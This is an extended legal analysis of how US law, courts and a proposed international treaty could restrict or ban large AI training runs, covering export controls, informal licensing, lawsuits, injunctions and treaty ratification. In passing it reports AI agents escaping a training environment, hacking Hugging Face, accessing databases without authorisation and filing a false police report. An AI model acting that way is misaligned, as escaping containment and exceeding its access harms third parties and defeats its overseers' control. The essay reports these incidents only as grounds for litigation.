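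A court would probably be sceptical, because the Act's stated aims concern exports and foreign threats, and most models contribute to a weapon only if somebody later misuses them. Even if the government won, it would have to connect each run to a weapon. The number of operations would not establish that connection, so this power could not support a ban at 10^26 operations either.

### How the threat of an order could still affect training

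A government that can't forbid a training run can still make the finished model less valuable. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training expects to sell the model, and a letter like the one in June could suddenly remove most of its customers. Officials could raise this possibility before the run began and ask the developer to delay it or make it smaller. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409.

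How well this works depends partly on whether a company can verify its users' nationality. The June letter led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from everyone else at short notice. A company that expected another letter could verify nationality in advance and keep selling to Americans. It would still lose its foreign sales, but it might judge that the home market justified the training run.

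The threat is weakest against a company that wants a model mainly for its own research. Such a company could train the model, let only its American staff use it, and have them use it to help build the next one. People who favour a training ban worry particularly about AI being used to build more AI, and export law hardly restricts this. Restrictions on sales may even encourage it by making in-house use the best remaining way to profit from the model.

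### Licensing without a statute

Some critics say the June order, together with what followed, amounts to a licensing system that Congress never approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes this argument most fully. On June 26, the day the government partly lifted the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said officials had asked for it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. In August, officials reportedly finished the framework for voluntary review but did not publish it. The think tank concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

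Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes Lutnick's decision to partly lift the order as the start of a new regulatory regime. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a developer can apparently release a model over officials' objections but knows it might face legal and financial retaliation.

This is not licensing in law, because no rule made it illegal to release Fable 5 on June 9 or would have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But the practical effect is close to licensing, at least for a company that would rather wait 12 days than risk a letter. OpenAI's case is good evidence for the critics because Altman said openly that the company had planned a wider release and narrowed it at the government's request. But it is only one case, and a company might agree to a short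 delay because it shared the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill.

Informal licensing lacks most of the safeguards that make formal licensing tolerable to companies. Anthropic had no published test to pass, no deadline for a decision and no hearing. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would require written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. The June letter, by contrast, was to last until the Commerce Department replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Officials could also favor a politically friendly company over its rivals, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

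The system also depends on companies choosing not to sue. Anthropic negotiated, and got its models back sooner than it could have expected a final judgment. A developer facing a permanent loss of its foreign customers would have much more reason to sue, and could then challenge the weak hosted-access theory in court. So far, the approvals that critics describe have all concerned who may use a finished model, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not need permission to train one.

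## Lawsuits and court orders that could stop training

Several plaintiffs have asked American judges to stop companies from training more capable models, but none appears to have won such an order by early December 2026. A judge can order a defendant to stop doing something, interpret an existing law as forbidding it, or order a government to carry out a legal duty. But judges do not ordinarily set general numerical limits, such as a ban on all training runs above 10^26 operations, because courts settle disputes between the parties before them.

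Courts sometimes impose numerical limits to remedy a proven violation. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of the prisons' design capacity, because overcrowding had made medical care unconstitutionally bad. A judge could in principle cap one developer's training compute in the same way, or a developer could accept a cap in a settlement, but the cap would not apply to its competitors.

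### Suits filed in 2026

Four nonprofits filed the broadest suit on November 12 in San Francisco, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the filing date, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

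The proposed limit depends on ability instead of compute, and it differs for each company. A defendant whose best model trailed its rivals' would have to stay behind them, while a company outside the suit could overtake all five. The order would also be hard to enforce, since a new model may be better at mathematics but worse at writing. Judges are reluctant to punish a defendant for disobeying an unclear order, so a judge who wanted to grant the request might well replace "more capable" with a compute threshold.

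| Plaintiff | Date | Defendants | Limit sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026, with a motion on September 28 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | September 29 | OpenAI | No access to other people's computers without permission, and safer development practices |
| Eight states, suing separately | October 14 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
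| Four nonprofits | November 12 | Five developers | No model more capable than each company's current best |

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models, but not because of Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that the company announced the pause on the Friday before the motion, after an agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot.

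Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate case alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. A court order to stop would protect a company from that accusation, because complying would not require an agreement with its rivals.

Earlier lawsuits had little success. In 2023, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products and their further development, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They withdrew the case within months. A federal judge dismissed a similar complaint in 2024, partly because it was full of policy grievances that were not for a court to address. In 2025, a Hawaii resident sought a restraining order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved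 it had adequate safeguards. According to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. That suit does not appear to have produced an order either.

### Who may sue

Suppose a nonprofit wants a judge to stop a company's upcoming training run of 5×10^26 operations. In a federal court, the nonprofit would need standing, which means showing that it faces an actual or imminent injury of its own, that the defendant is causing that injury, and that a court order would help.

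A fear that everyone shares is a weak basis for standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad, and some had spent money on travel to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the harm was not "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they feared. In 2024 the Court unanimously rejected, for lack of standing, a suit over the abortion drug mifepristone by medical groups that said they had diverted resources to oppose it. A nonprofit that sued to stop a training run because of such a fear would probably lose in federal court for the same reason.

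Someone a model has already harmed would also have difficulty getting a court order. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a motorist until he passed out, but the Court would not let him seek an order against chokeholds because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. He could still sue for damages. To get an order, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, would have to show that it was likely to be hacked again.

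State courts set their own rules on who can sue, which is one reason to sue in San Francisco. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that lost staff time can meet this requirement. The association's employees had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy that they believed threatened its mission. The four nonprofits say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

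That gives them a fair chance, but the defendants will ask what work the groups gave up. OpenAI could ask LASST the same question. LASST says the hack forced it to spend time educating regulators and the public about the dangers, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI could argue that a group founded to make technology safer does this anyway.

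A state attorney general avoids most of these difficulties, because consumer protection laws usually let officials sue without an injury of their own. The Florida Attorney General brought the June complaint under such a law. The difficulty for Florida is reach, because orders under that law are "effective throughout the state" and OpenAI has its headquarters in California. California's attorney general would be the best-placed plaintiff, because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there and the Unfair Competition Law lets that office seek an injunction without having lost anything.

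### Proving a harm that has not happened

*Sancho v. Department of Energy* is the closest precedent for a suit against a technology that might end the world. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create black holes or other matter that could destroy the planet. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost, too little to make the collider a major federal project subject to environmental review. In 2010 an appeals court held that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown no credible threat of harm. It added that an order against the American government would not stop the European organisation that ran the collider.

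Plaintiffs suing an AI developer have two advantages over those who sued over the collider. The defendant itself controls the training run, and its leaders have described the danger. The collider's physicists said it was safe, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Plaintiffs in suits from 2023, 2025 and 2026 have also relied on Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, though the Hawaii plaintiff concedes that he was probably joking.

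These statements are useful evidence, but they mostly concern AI in general. A judge can't infer from a 25% estimate for the technology's whole future how likely one run, starting in January, is to hurt anybody. The nonprofits also cite real incidents, including unauthorised access to databases and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents show that further hacking is a realistic prospect, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction.

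Courts have occasionally stopped an activity because of predicted harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site above an old coal mine, although the site had permits and had not yet poisoned anyone. Experts had testified that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. One justice wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. Plaintiffs in an AI case would want a judge to adopt that view, but it was one justice's opinion, and the majority had evidence about the dangers of a specific site.

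### Which law the developer would be breaking

**Public nuisance** is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. It is the main theory in the nonprofits' suit. Nagle's *Just the Docs* describes the suit as a single claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs base their claim on violations of other laws. The law also covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so plaintiffs can sue before the damage occurs.

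California courts are relatively open to nuisance claims against manufacturers. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. Both cases concerned injuries that had already occurred.

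The nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct is contrary to SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*. The companies can answer that legislators considered those risks and chose disclosure over a ban. This answer is good but not conclusive, because a practice can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if the legislature hasn't prohibited it. A judge could also decline to decide the case because it depends on complicated economic policy, as some California courts have done.

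*American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) supports that reluctance. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts asked a federal court to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies and lower the cap each year. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the Clean Air Act had displaced any such claim under federal common law, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had not yet set limits for existing power plants. Justice Ginsburg wrote that an expert agency is better equipped to set such limits than judges, who can't commission studies or invite public comment. The ruling left open whether state nuisance claims could proceed, so it doesn't defeat the California suit. But a judge asked to choose a compute threshold, and to lower it as algorithms improved, would face the same problem.

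LASST's claim is narrower, and its facts are firmer. It says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when about 700 agents hacked Hugging Face. A state law in force since January 2026 stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. OpenAI, which calls the suit completely without merit, could still argue that nobody at the company "knowingly" accessed anything, as the computer crime law requires. If LASST won, the order would forbid break-ins rather than training itself, but a developer that couldn't guarantee its agents would stay contained while they practised with tools might have to suspend those runs to avoid contempt.

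Florida and the eight states suing OpenAI mainly allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT and harmed children, although they also allege public nuisance. A judge can remedy deception by requiring warnings or forbidding false statements, but would need another reason to forbid the development of new models.

A company that carries out an **abnormally dangerous activity**, such as blasting with explosives, is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A developer who says that no precaution can make its models fully safe comes close to meeting one of the usual tests. But courts mostly use this doctrine to award damages after the harm has happened, and they apply it sparingly. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

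A lawsuit over **environmental review** has stopped an experiment before. The National Institutes of Health had approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's group sued, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld an order halting the test because officials had not properly examined whether the bacteria might spread. The court cancelled a wider order that had stopped the agency from approving any similar experiment. The scientists ran their test in 1987.

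Rifkin's group won because the experiment needed a federal agency's approval, and the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major actions. A private training run needs no such approval, so a court has nothing to review unless the run uses a federal supercomputer or depends on a federal permit. A licensing system would change this, since every licence might then need its own environmental review. But the Act only requires agencies to study the consequences, and they may go ahead afterwards. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how extensive these studies must be.

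### The test for an injunction

A trial can take years and a training run takes months, so the nonprofit would ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. In federal court it must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), when it lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California. The Court said it was not enough for environmental groups to show that the sonar might harm whales.

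An older formula shows why the word "likely" matters so much. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the chance that the plaintiff deserves to win, and each H is the irreparable harm that side would suffer from a wrong decision. Suppose the nonprofit has a 10% chance and a delay would cost the developer $500 million. The injunction is then justified if the harm from refusing it exceeds $4.5 billion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, at $10 million per life, comes to $10 billion, so the nonprofit should win. At 1 in 10,000 it comes to $1 billion, and it should lose.

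Nobody can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten. The formula would also let anyone who could describe a large enough catastrophe stop almost anything, including the collider. Federal courts avoid that result by requiring that irreparable harm be likely, but this requirement also makes it very hard for them to act against a danger that is improbable and enormous. California judges have somewhat more discretion because they can accept a weaker showing on one factor if the other is strong.

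A private plaintiff also normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. Few nonprofits could post a $500 million bond, though judges can set a lower figure. Florida's courts may excuse the state from posting a bond. The developer would raise the same constitutional defences that it would use against a statute.

### Whom an order would bind

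An injunction binds the defendant and its officers and employees. Like a stop order under the FRONTIER Act, it also binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break it. However, a rival developer could start the same run the next day. The nonprofits reduce this problem by suing five developers at once, but developers outside the case, including every Chinese one, would still be free to train.

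In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably may not issue an injunction broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case arose after three federal judges issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. The ruling would hardly affect a suit against a developer, because a court cannot halt a training run for one plaintiff and let it continue for everyone else. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. An order to turn it off necessarily helps the rest of the street.

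The ruling matters more when a developer challenges a government's ban. If OpenAI won an injunction against an unlawful executive order, the order might still apply to Google until Google sued too. Developers could avoid this by bringing a class action or, if an agency had issued the ban as a rule, by asking the court to set aside the whole rule.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have made companies destroy existing models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, first did this in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms trained on data it had collected from children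 without their parents' consent.

Whether a company must delete a model depends on where the training data came from, not on how much computation the training used. A company must delete even a small face recognition model if it obtained the photographs unlawfully, but it can keep a model trained with 10^27 operations on licensed text. After a deletion, the company may train a replacement of any size on lawful data. The developer of a model like Grok 4 would lose about $490 million worth of computing if it had to delete the model, by Epoch AI's estimate. That risk gives developers a strong reason to check their data, but no reason to train smaller models.

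In a 2023 FTC settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and a settlement with either could in theory include limits on training. The settlement would bind only the company that signed it, and the FTC would need to connect the limits to an unfair or deceptive practice.

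Copyright law also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, but the largest American AI case ended without an order to destroy a model. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors at least $1.5 billion for downloading millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. Courts disagree about whether a model is itself a copy. In November 2025 a London judge ruled that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy, and a week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised.

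### Courts that ordered governments to protect people

Plaintiffs can also sue the state for failing to regulate, and this has worked for climate change. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, and nearly 900 citizens sued the Netherlands. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019 under the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It left the choice of measures to the government.

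In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heatwaves. It found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life, partly because it had never worked out how much carbon the country could still emit. Four women who had also sued as individuals failed to show that they were affected seriously enough. The court again let the state choose how to comply with the ruling.

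A claimant could argue that the same reasoning requires a training ban, starting with the state's knowledge of the danger. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The state could not easily reply that a ban in one small country would achieve little, because the Dutch court rejected that argument about emissions.

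The claim becomes much weaker when the judge has to decide what the state must do. The 25% emissions cut in *Urgenda* was the bottom of a range that the UN's climate panel had published and the Netherlands had accepted for developed countries. No comparable agreement exists on how much training compute is safe, and legislators chose the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations mostly to trigger paperwork. The European Court of Human Rights also said it had designed its approach specifically for climate change.

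An older case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), fits AI better. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights held that the state had violated the right to life, and that governments must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. A claimant could argue that large training runs are such an activity and that the EU's AI Act leaves them largely unsupervised until release. A court would probably order some kind of supervision at most, which a government could provide through inspections or licensing without banning anything.

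American courts offer even less help to people trying to force the government to act against a danger. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers repeatedly saw signs that a father was beating his four-year-old son but left the boy in his care, and the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sought a federal plan to phase out fossil fuels, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that judges had no power to order one.

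A US judge can, however, order an agency to do what a statute requires. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court told the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, because the Clean Air Act covered those gases and the agency had refused to act for reasons the Act did not allow. No federal statute yet requires an agency to assess the danger of training runs. If Congress passed one and the agency ignored it, a state could sue to force a decision, but the agency might then decide that no ban was needed.

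## A treaty ban and how it becomes domestic law

A ban in one country leaves developers in other countries free to train, and governments usually bind one another by treaty. No government appears to have proposed a treaty that caps training compute. Private groups have been drafting such treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods. For the United States to join, two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses of Congress would have to approve the agreement. Congress would then have to pass a statute, because a treaty alone cannot make violations punishable by prison.

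### What the MIRI draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until the danger has passed, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The costs below use the same median rental price as before.

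| Training | Rule under the draft | Cost at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed | $23,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only | $2.3 million |
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with exceptions | None |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10^23 operations | $235,000 |

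The main limit is lower than the training compute of many models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3×10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict the scale at which models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The draft treats small changes to old models more leniently than the Sanders–Casar pause does. The hospital that wanted to fine-tune Llama 3 with 10^20 operations could do so without permission.

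Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Even at an optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster would be nearly useless for a forbidden run. Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

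The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so after three years a run of 10^24 operations would match one of 2.7×10^25 today. Governments would therefore have to forbid work on much better general training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on more efficient AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the research that the technical body prohibits.

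An executive council would run the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could order up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But it would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Under the MIRI draft, each country could still rely on its own intelligence services and on the permanent monitoring of declared sites.

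**Responses to violations** would start with measures such as trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could hack a project to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that basis is weak because the right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. The clause would be awkward even between members, because American senators, for example, would have to agree in advance not to treat a justified Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas as aggression.

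### A licensing system modelled on nuclear agreements

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a system that would let large training runs continue under supervision. National regulators would assess runs above a threshold, initially 10^26 operations, and each run might eventually need their approval. An international agency would set common standards and check that countries applied them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that complied.

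The last part copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

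Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling and that countries without access would resent it, as some resent the nuclear treaty. China would probably be outside the agency at first. This is a serious gap because China has the second most capable developers and a growing chip industry.

A licensing treaty would be easier to join than MIRI's because no country would have to give up large training runs. It would work only if regulators could tell in advance which runs were safe, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can. Some proposals combine the two approaches. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds for training compute. Their bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The two that would ban training only above 10^27 would require licences or monitoring from 10^25.

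### Getting the agreement through Congress

The MIRI draft has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, so negotiators would have to write one. The draft reads more like a list of necessary controls than a finished treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are not experts in international law.

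If a future president signed the agreement, the government would have to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decided whether to ratify, under a rule that the United States generally accepts. Signing would not impose any obligation on developers. The president would then send the treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it. If all 100 senators voted, the treaty would need 67 votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it.

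The president could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement by ordinary legislation. NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, took this route in 1993 and passed the Senate by 61 to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty. President Nixon also used this route in 1972 for an interim agreement that limited offensive missiles, although he sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate alone. With the filibuster in place, this route would need votes from four Republican senators instead of 11, plus a majority in the House. Congress could also put the domestic ban and its penalties in the same bill.

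Delay is a particular problem for a training ban because the draft would let people keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, however large. A developer who saw ratification coming would have a strong reason to finish its biggest run before that cutoff. Governments could reduce this incentive by passing their own pauses before they ratified, or by exempting only models that existed on the day of signature.

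### Why a ratified treaty would not bind developers

The U.S. Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts apply only some of them directly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans facing criminal charges, including José Medellín, about their treaty right to contact their consulate. Texas had sentenced Medellín to death for murder. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review all 51 cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction bound Texas.

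A treaty is self-executing if courts can apply it without a further statute. The Supreme Court looks to the treaty's text to decide whether the parties intended this. In *Medellín*, it held that a country that "undertakes to comply" with a ruling has promised future action by its government rather than directed its courts to enforce the ruling. Under the similarly worded MIRI draft, each government "agrees to ban and prohibit" large runs and must pass whatever statutes it needs to punish forbidden research. An American court would almost certainly find that the agreement is not self-executing. Until Congress passed a statute, a company could legally exceed 10^24 operations even though the United States had agreed to ban such runs.

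Negotiators could partly solve this problem by writing that no person may train a model above the limit, and the Senate could state that it wants courts to apply the rule directly. That might support an injunction. But American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, and only Congress can fund an enforcement agency.

The Court held in *Medellín* that only Congress, not the president, can turn such a treaty into domestic law, and it put Bush's instruction in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. A president who ratified the MIRI draft and then ordered developers to obey it without a statute would therefore probably lose in court.

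### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as an example of how Congress can apply a treaty to private industry. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires each member country to make the same conduct a crime for its own people. It also covers ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can be made into weapons.

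| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| US signature | January 1993 | No procedure yet |
| Senate consent | April 1997, by 74 to 26 | 67 votes, if every senator votes |
| Entry into force | April 1997 | No date or condition yet |
| Criminal statute | October 1998 | Needed before courts can punish anyone |
| Detailed rules for industry | December 1999 | Chip registers due within 120 days of entry into force |

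Congress passed the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention about 18 months after the convention took effect, and the Commerce Department took another 14 months to publish the rules on what companies had to declare. As a result, the United States submitted its declarations late. The same delay would put it in breach of the MIRI draft treaty almost immediately, so Congress should pass the implementing statute for that treaty before the president ratifies it.

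The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it a crime to develop, make, possess or use a chemical weapon, punishable by a prison term of any length. An equivalent Act for AI would have to define a training run, set the thresholds and penalties, and require owners to register large clusters. It might also have to provide for moving some smaller clusters into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could do this by using its power to take private property for public purposes, which would mean paying the owners.

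Congress can also weaken a treaty through the law that implements it. The 1998 Act lets the president refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress added the same clause to a training ban, China would presumably demand an equivalent one, and either country could then keep inspectors out of the sites that worried the other most.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows how courts read such a statute. Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, and she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, and she received six years in prison. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Six justices held that the statute did not cover a local assault that state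 law could already punish, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant it to.

*Bond* should pose little problem for a compute threshold, because a number is less ambiguous than the phrase "chemical weapon." It matters more for the research limits. A prosecutor who charged a student over a paper on training methods would have to show that Congress clearly intended the law to cover that kind of work.

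Bond's lawyers also asked the Court to limit or overturn *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Before that case, Congress had passed a statute protecting migratory birds, and lower courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, on behalf of Canada, to protect the same birds, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld the second statute 7 to 2. Congress may therefore sometimes do under a treaty what it could not do without one. The *Bond* majority left the precedent standing, but Justices Scalia and Thomas would have rejected *Holland*'s reasoning. A ban on large runs would hardly need *Holland*, because the commerce power already covers them. The precedent would be more useful for banning unpaid research with no obvious market.

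### Constitutional rights and foreign inspectors

Congress cannot use a treaty to get around the Bill of Rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let the government try servicemen's wives before military courts overseas, even though agreements with the host countries allowed it. The wives were American civilians and had a right to a jury.

The First Amendment would therefore apply to the MIRI draft as it does to any other law. Courts would probably uphold the limit on operations, for the same reasons as a purely domestic limit. They would probably strike down the ban on publishing and teaching certain research, since they almost never let the government forbid publication in advance. The Senate could consent to the treaty with a reservation, a statement that the United States does not accept part of it. The Senate did this in 1992 with a human rights treaty that requires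 countries to prohibit war propaganda. A reservation would protect American researchers but would also let better training methods spread, which would weaken the compute limit everywhere.

Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment problem, because the government generally needs a warrant to search private premises without the owner's consent. The Senate addressed this in 1997 by requiring warrants for Chemical Weapons Convention inspections when an owner refuses entry, including a criminal warrant for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. A criminal warrant requires probable cause, and officials enforcing the MIRI draft would have 24 hours to show it, perhaps using secret intelligence from China.

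The draft would also give foreign officials power over American companies. A developer in Texas would need a Chinese inspector's written approval for any run above 10^22 operations. A court might well object to a foreign official deciding what an American may lawfully do. Congress could reduce that risk by having an American official make the formal decision after hearing the inspector's objection.

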